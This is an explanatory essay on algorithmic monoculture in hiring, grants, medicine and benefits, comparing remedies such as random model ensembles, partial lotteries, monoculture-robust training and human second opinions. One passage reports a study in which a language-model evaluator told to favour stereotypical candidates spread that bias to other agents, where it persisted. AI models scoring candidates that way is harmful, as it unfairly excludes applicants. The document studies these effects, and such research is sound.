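People disagree about how bad repeated failure is, so no single number can satisfy all of them. Evaluators can publish enough figures for each reader to apply their own rule. The table shows a minimum set of figures for the worked case.

| Figure | Human judges | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals at each institution | 1,000 | 600 |
| People with 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures | 7,290; 2,430; 270; 10 | 9,400; 0; 0; 600 |
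| People expected to fail everywhere if errors were independent | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that a second institution repeats the first one's error | 10% | 100% |
| Error rate in the worst-served group found | 10% | 80% |
| People whom a single fault could shut out everywhere | 0 | 10,000 |

In hiring, where the right answers are usually unknown, the evaluator would have to count refusals instead of errors in the first five rows, and should label them that way. The evaluator should also report each group's error rate with the number of members tested and the smallest problem that a sample of that size could reliably detect. Otherwise, when no problem shows up for a small group, readers can't tell whether the model treats that group well or the evaluator tested too few of its members to detect one.

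## Which remedies stop the same people being failed?

If an institution finds that its model refuses the same people as other institutions' models, it can spread refusals across more people, or look for the mistaken refusals and correct them. Spreading refusals doesn't require anyone to know which ones were mistaken, but it usually means refusing some people who would otherwise have been accepted. Correcting mistakes needn't harm anyone else unless people are competing for places, but someone has to find the mistakes first.

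### Choosing a model at random

Creel and Hellman prefer to spread the refusals across more people. They point out that a program that could identify the people a model misclassifies would not have misclassified them. They recommend "random classifier ensembles", which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had proposed in 2017. A developer builds several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, and the system picks one at random for each decision.

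In the earlier example, Juan and Alice are both qualified, but one model rejects Juan and another rejects Alice. If each of three employers chose between the two models at random, each applicant would have a one-in-eight chance of being rejected by all three. Either Juan or Alice would certainly be rejected by all three if the employers shared one model. Creel and Hellman add that, with random choice, every successful applicant would still be chosen for a reason, because some model judged them to be among the best.

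The system must pick a model at random again for each employer. If a vendor picked one model per applicant and reused the result, anyone that model wrongly refused would still be refused by every employer using the vendor. There are also other ways to use several models. The table assumes three models with independent errors, each of which wrongly refuses 6% of the 10,000 people in the worked case.

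| How three institutions use the models | Failures in total | People who fail everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| All share one model | 1,800 | 600 |
| Each decision uses a model drawn at random | 1,800 | 91 |
| Each institution keeps its own model | 1,800 | 2 |
| All follow the majority of the three models | 311 | 104 |

The random draw leaves 91 people with nothing, mostly because it can pick the same mistaken model three times in a row. Giving each institution its own model avoids this. The majority vote makes the same mistakes at every institution, but it makes far fewer of them, so it does less total harm than separate models unless being refused three times is about 18 times as bad as being refused once. Real models' errors overlap, which would make all three alternatives to the single model less effective.

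### Drawing lots for borderline cases

Jain and colleagues would instead hold the lottery among the applicants. They start from Broome's view that everyone with a claim to a scarce good should have some chance of getting it, but they take seriously an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. It would seem very unfair if a patient with a 1% chance of surviving with a new kidney won it in a lottery over a patient with a 99% chance. They therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives places to those with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cut-off.

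Suppose three institutions use one model to rank the same 1,000 applicants. Each has 250 grants, and a person can receive more than one. Of the top 125 applicants, 80% deserve a grant, compared with 60% of the next 125, 56% of the 125 after that and 30% of the remaining 625. Under the partial lottery, each institution gives grants to the top 125 and draws lots among the next 250 for its other 125 grants. Under the full lottery, each applicant's chance of a grant is proportional to the share of deserving people in their band.

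| | No lottery | Partial lottery | Full lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grants going to deserving people | 70% | 69% | 51% |
| Chance of at least one grant, ranks 1–125 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Ranks 126–250 | 100% | 87.5% | 72% |
| Ranks 251–375 | 0% | 87.5% | 69% |
| Ranks 376–1,000 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| People with no grant | 750 | 656 | 446 |

The partial lottery reduces accuracy very little, because the people just above and just below the line are almost equally deserving. It helps the 125 people just below the line, but the 625 further down still get nothing. About 188 of those 625 deserve a grant, compared with 70 of the 125. A partial lottery is therefore a poor remedy for a subgroup whose members the model scores far too low. The full lottery reaches these people, but almost half of its grants go to people who don't deserve one.

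If the grants were jobs and nobody could take more than one, a lottery would only change which 750 people got them.

Jain and colleagues tested their proposal on Swiss data about unemployed people, with the aim of helping those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When they selected the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, they were right only 63.3% of the time. Drawing lots for half of the places among people near the cut-off lowered this figure by just 0.8%. In a separate simulation with at least three institutions, a partial lottery lowered expected accuracy by about 2% and reduced the share of people excluded by every institution by more than 20%.

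They also tried drawing lots where the predictions were least certain. They trained 11 models on different random halves of the data and gave places to everyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter. They drew lots for the remaining places, with better odds for people whom more of the models had put in the top quarter. With one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lot and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a similar amount of randomization near the cut-off. But anyone whom all 11 models wrongly left out of the top quarter still had no chance of a place.

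A third version held a lottery among people who were unlike most others in the data, since they might include an overlooked subgroup. In one test, the lottery shared 1.2% of the places among 20% of the people, so each had only about a 1.5% chance of winning one.

Some research funders already use partial lotteries, often to save reviewers from debating small differences between proposals. But a small difference in score can still decide whether a proposal enters the lottery. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) gives an example in which two proposals have equal chances of the last award. If a third proposal's score rises just enough to join them, its chance jumps from zero to a third, while theirs fall from a half to a third. The paper proposes a lottery in which small changes in scores cause only small changes in chances.

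Human inconsistency also gives people varying results, but Jain and colleagues don't consider it a substitute for a designed lottery. A judge's moods won't necessarily favour people with stronger claims, and social biases often concentrate bad outcomes on marginalized groups. Jain and colleagues also reject lotteries in criminal justice, because a court must decide each defendant's case separately rather than compare defendants' claims.

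### Several models from one dataset

Institutions that want different models may have only one dataset to train them on. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether one dataset can yield several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. They call a training method "individually monoculture-robust" for a person if every model it produces is likely to be accurate and the chance that all of them misjudge that person is below a set limit. A weaker "expected" version limits only the average of this chance across all people.

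The simplest method is to split the data and train each model on a separate part. If one such model has a 10% chance of misjudging someone, three have a 0.1% chance of all misjudging that person. But each model learns from fewer records. If that raised the chance of a mistake to 20%, all three would still fail the person just 0.8% of the time, but each institution would make twice as many mistakes about people like them.

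The paper's main result is about models trained on the same data. Many training methods make random choices, such as the order of the records, and a number called a seed fixes these choices. A method is "pointwise replicable" if, with the same seed, the chance that two samples of data lead it to give a person different answers is at most a small number, ρ.

This sounds like the opposite of diversity, but it means that a person's result depends mostly on the seed, which a developer can change. Suppose the method has a chance *q* of misjudging a person, where *q* is below one half. Each seed has a usual answer for that person, and at most a share 2*q* of seeds can have a wrong one. On most datasets, at most a share √ρ of seeds depart from their usual answer. A model trained with a new seed therefore misjudges the person with a probability of at most 2*q* + √ρ, and the chance that *k* such models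 all do so is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

This holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets. If *q* is 10% and ρ is 0.0001, then on at least 99% of datasets, the chance that three models all misjudge the person is at most 0.9%. With one shared model, the chance would be 10%.

However, replicability requires a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the dataset unless the developer needs replicability for another reason. The guarantee also doesn't cover anyone the method misjudges at least half the time. That could include many people in the worked case's subgroup, whom the model wrongly refuses 80% of the time.

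No method can learn about people who are missing from the data. If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of its members. All the models trained on that dataset may then reject qualified members of the group, however many the developer trains. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

Adapting every model from the same foundation model creates another shared risk. Suppose a foundation model is equally likely to be good or bad. Models built on a good one never misjudge a certain person, while each model built on a bad one independently misjudges that person 20% of the time. Three models with separate foundations would all fail this person 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for three models that share a foundation.

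Institutions that buy models have less control over how developers train them. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, somewhat more applicants got no interviews when every firm used models from the same company, or the latest models, than when firms chose models at random.

### When the models talk to each other

Mixing models may not help if they see each other's opinions. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of language models that discussed a task over five rounds. In the hiring test, four evaluators scored how well a résumé fitted a job. The test used 200 pairs of jobs and résumés, with 40 versions of each that suggested different sexes and ethnicities.

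As the discussion went on, the evaluators' scores became more alike and changed less from round to round. When the researchers instructed one evaluator to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds, the bias spread to the others and persisted after the instruction was removed.

Scores varied somewhat but this pattern remained when each test was run ten times with different random seeds, and when each evaluator used a different language model. In a separate test, groups of models that wrote and reviewed code produced up to 50% fewer security flaws overall, but certain kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds. These were often the same kinds for different models.

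These results don't contradict Cohen and colleagues' theorem. In their method, a new seed trains a new model, while a new seed for a finished language model only changes which of its possible answers it gives. The groups also shared their opinions, unlike employers who decide separately. An institution that wants several models' opinions should therefore probably collect them before any model sees the others'.

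### A second opinion

Human reviewers can correct a model's mistakes only if they disagree with it when it is wrong. Suppose reviewers at each institution examine all 600 wrongful refusals in the worked case. If they judge every file afresh and err independently on 10% of them, each institution corrects 540 refusals, and fewer than one person on average is still refused everywhere. If they judge only one file in five afresh and accept the model's answer on the rest, each institution corrects 108, and about 331 people are still refused everywhere. Reviewing only a random tenth of the refusals, however carefully, would correct at most a tenth of the mistakes.

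Recent evidence suggests that people can defer strongly to biased AI advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview. Without advice, or with advice that favoured no race, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias. The résumés were about equally good, so participants could not tell from a candidate's qualifications that the advice was wrong.

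In medicine, expertise only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. A second reading would help a patient much less if the second reader had seen the same wrong suggestion.

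Explaining an AI's recommendations doesn't consistently reduce deference to them and can increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

Other reviewers rely on their own judgment. The EU Policy Lab, part of the European Commission's research service, reported an experiment (2024) in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions and largely ignored the AI's advice. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the lab's later account, adds that the professionals were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Judges also often overrule algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations only 70% of the time.

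But overruling a model is useful only if the reviewer is right. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to hire worse employees. An institution should therefore measure how many of the model's mistakes its reviewers correct and how many new ones they introduce, not just how often they disagree with it. If reviewers recorded a judgment before seeing the model's score, the score couldn't influence that judgment, though this would take more of their time.

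Better targeting can reduce the amount of review needed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks decisions by how strongly bias seems to have affected them. In its tests, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random 5%. This kind of ranking can't be expected to find people a model misjudges for reasons unrelated to bias.

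### Fixing the fault

If an institution knows which subgroup its model fails and can recognize the members, it can send their cases to someone who judges them better. If all three institutions in the worked case send the subgroup to the human judges, the number of people failed by all three falls from 600 to about 200, nearly all of them outside the subgroup.

A developer may also be able to repair the model, and sharing a model then becomes an advantage. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when everyone uses one algorithm, its ranking directly determines who gets hired, so discrimination may be easier to find and remove. If 100 employers share a faulty model, one investigation and one repair could help applicants to all of them. The vendor could also run the repaired model on stored applications to find people the old one wrongly rejected.

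Customers may configure the same software differently, so a single repair may not reach all of them. Sharing software also makes them all dependent on one company. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a long outage at a large vendor such as HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

Repair also depends on finding the fault, whereas lotteries and separate models can help people whom no audit has found.

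### Choosing a remedy

When each case has a right answer, as in diagnosis or a benefits claim, correcting mistakes is better than spreading them across different people. A benefits office should repair the model, send groups for whom it is less accurate to a better process and offer an independent appeal, rather than draw lots among people who are all legally entitled to payment. A hospital can do much the same, with a second doctor reading the scan before seeing the model's answer. Bail decisions also need independent review, even though courts often can't tell afterwards whether a refusal was mistaken.

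When places are limited and several people have similar claims, a partial lottery or a variety of models makes more sense. Both can stop the same people from missing out every time, though neither increases the number of places. Separate lotteries are especially useful for grants or interviews, because one person might otherwise receive several while someone almost as deserving receives none.

Employers have a fixed number of vacancies, but they also misjudge who is qualified. They should therefore look for groups the model underrates before drawing lots among borderline candidates, because the model's scores determine who counts as borderline.
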